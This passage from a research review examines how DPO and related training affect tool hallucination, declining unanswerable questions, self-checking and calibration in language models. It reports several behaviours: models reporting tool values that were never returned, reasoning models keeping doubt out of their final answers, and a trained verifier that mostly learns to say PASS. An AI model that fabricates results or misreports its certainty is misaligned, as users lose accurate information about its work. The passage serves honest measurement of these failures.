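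These results show that preference training can reduce tool hallucination without loss of skill, but neither model had gone through the reinforcement learning that caused the damage in Yin and colleagues' experiment, so the effect on reasoning models remains untested. The 8B model also improved when it wrote its own responses, although writing an honest response is harder than choosing one from four. Its overall score on this test, with GPT-4 Turbo classifying the responses, rose from 34.8 to 66.1.

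DPO can also lower accuracy if the loss covers too much text. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025) found that DPO on whole conversations lowered accuracy on three of four question sets, and that DPO on single responses usually did better. This is probably because whole conversations include the tools' output, which the model doesn't write and has no reason to learn. The choice of β made little difference.

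Reinforcement learning may be another way to avoid the trade-off. *KARL* (2026) found that several earlier methods for teaching models to decline questions made them considerably less accurate, including one with separate rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It reports a better balance with a reward that depends on what the model appears to know.

Some tool hallucinations can be caught without retraining the model. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple program that rejects any call to an unregistered tool, or to a real tool with arguments it doesn't accept. This would catch an invented catalogue search, but not the address in Foodville, which the model wrote as ordinary text without making a call. It also wouldn't stop a valid call to an irrelevant tool.

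Neither benchmark covers tools that exist but fail. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies models that report values their tools never returned. A model trained to detect that a tool is missing from a list won't necessarily detect that a search returned nothing.

### Declining questions about images

DPO can have very different effects on different models, even with the same kind of training. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested three models on 900 questions that nobody could answer from the image, such as a question about the last sentence of a closed book. They trained the models on 10,000 examples and also tried an instruction to refuse if the image doesn't contain enough evidence. These are the shares of questions that each model declined:

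| Model | Untrained | Instruction only | DPO only | DPO and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% | 40.4% | 75.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% | 31.1% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% | 88.7% | 92.8% |

DPO greatly changed the Qwen model but barely changed the larger InternVL model, for which an instruction alone worked much better than DPO. For Yin and colleagues, the instruction was nearly useless and DPO helped, the reverse of the InternVL result. Results from a single model therefore can't show how well DPO teaches abstention in general.

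Suresh and colleagues found no detectable loss of accuracy on MMMU, a broad test of questions about images, though the measurement was too imprecise to rule out a drop of a couple of points. None of the trained models refused to describe an image, but this is a weak check for excessive caution because that task is very different from the questions the models learned to decline. A better check would use answerable questions that closely resemble the unanswerable ones.

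A high refusal rate can also hide bad responses. After DPO, up to 24.1% of the Qwen model's responses contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer, so the model had learned the wording of a refusal but did not always withhold the unsupported claim.

### Can the model catch its own wrong answers?

To admit a mistake, a model first has to notice it. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model prompted to reason step by step, solve problems from GSM8K. In a second prompt, they showed the model the problem and its own answer, and asked it to check the answer and finish with PASS or FAIL.

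The second prompt didn't include the original solution, so the test measures whether a model can catch its wrong answers, not its false steps.

Nikazad and Ramanujan trained two versions of the model with DPO, both with β = 0.1 and for one epoch. One learned from pairs of solutions, with a correct solution chosen over a wrong one. The other learned from pairs of checks, with the right verdict chosen over the wrong one. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

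| Training | Correct answers | Own errors flagged | False alarms (correct answers flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 291 of 350 (83.1%) | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 39 of 291 (13.4%) |
| Solution pairs | 303 of 350 (86.6%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) |
| Verdict pairs | 209 of 250 (83.6%) | 19 of 41 (46.3%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) |

Training on solutions produced 12 more correct answers, a gain of about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The drop in flagged errors is about 2.4 standard errors and is more likely to be real. After training, the model made 12 fewer errors but left 26 errors unflagged, up from 19, so it may be no safer for a user who relies on the model's own check.

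Training a model on verdict pairs to check answers reduced its false alarms but made it miss more errors. A model can produce both changes just by outputting PASS more often. Nikazad and Ramanujan emphasise the drop in false alarms and call the trained model a better-calibrated verifier, but that drop alone doesn't show better calibration.

Signal detection theory can distinguish a better ability to spot errors from a stricter threshold for reporting them. It treats the model as if it gave each answer a suspicion score and output FAIL when the score was above a threshold. Wrong answers get higher scores on average than right ones, but the two sets of scores overlap. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and a larger d′ means it can do so more reliably. Raising the threshold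 makes the model flag fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, but doesn't change d′.

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width,

d′ = z(share of errors flagged) − z(share of correct answers flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the untrained model, z(0.678) is 0.46 and z(0.134) is −1.11, so d′ is 1.57. The threshold is 1.11 standard deviations above the average score of a correct answer.

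| Training | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 | 1.11 |
| Solution pairs | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| Verdict pairs | 1.62 | 1.72 |

Verdict training barely changed d′, which measures how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones. It raised the threshold for saying FAIL considerably, so the model mainly learned to say PASS more often. This is somewhat useful because the model's FAIL verdicts were right more often, in 19 of 28 cases compared with 40 of 79 before training. But it's the wrong change for a developer who wants the model to admit more of its mistakes.

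An imbalance in the verdict pairs may be responsible. The untrained model gets most GSM8K problems right, so if the pairs used its answers in their natural proportions, PASS was usually the chosen verdict. DPO could then lower the loss on most pairs by making PASS more likely regardless of the problem. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers would remove this shortcut.

For solution training, d′ fell by 0.43, which suggests that the model became worse at spotting errors. But that fall is only about 1.5 standard errors. Each model also checked its own answers, so the 47 errors that remained after training may have been harder to spot. Having all three models check the same answers would settle this.

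### Saying "I don't know" and being sure

A model can express doubt in words or in the probabilities it assigns to its answers, and DPO can affect the two differently, as two studies of the open model Tülu 3 illustrate. Tülu 3's developers published a version after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the user states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Tülu 3 generally became better at declining unanswerable questions during fine-tuning and DPO, then worse during reinforcement learning. But on questions with missing context, like the one about the dog, it ended up worse than before any of this training, with the sharpest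 drop during fine-tuning.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their traces but left it out of their final answers, which is a form of unfaithfulness. Training on pairs of final answers would do little to make the model act on such doubts.

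Huang and colleagues looked at the probabilities. They gave the same versions of Tülu 3 their short factual questions, again with a cut-off of 0.95 for a confident answer:

| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before these stages | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

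DPO raised the number of confident errors from 258 to 621. Confident correct answers also increased, so the raw count overstates the problem, but the last column shows that confidence became a less reliable sign of accuracy. During the same training stage, Tülu 3 generally became more likely to decline unanswerable questions and more confident in its wrong answers to answerable ones.

The odds rule explains why DPO tends to produce overconfidence, even with fair labels. Suppose that for questions of a certain kind, answer A is right in 80% of the training examples and answer B in the other 20%. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest if the model gives A a probability of 80%, which is well calibrated. In DPO pairs made from the same examples, A beats B 80% of the time. If the reference model finds them equally likely, the optimal odds of A against B are

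4^(1/β)

At β = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, which is again 80%. At β = 0.1, they are about a million to one, and the model's probabilities no longer measure how likely an answer is to be right.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on Qwen3-4B and found that fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO (with a β of 0.05) and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. However, the rejected response in the DPO pairs for maths problems and trivia questions was an empty string. Those pairs taught the model that giving an answer was better than giving none, but never contrasted a right answer with a plausible wrong one. This recipe harmed calibration, but training on pairs that rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer might have a different effect.

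Switching to online reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO made it more accurate, but a measure of its overconfidence on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362.
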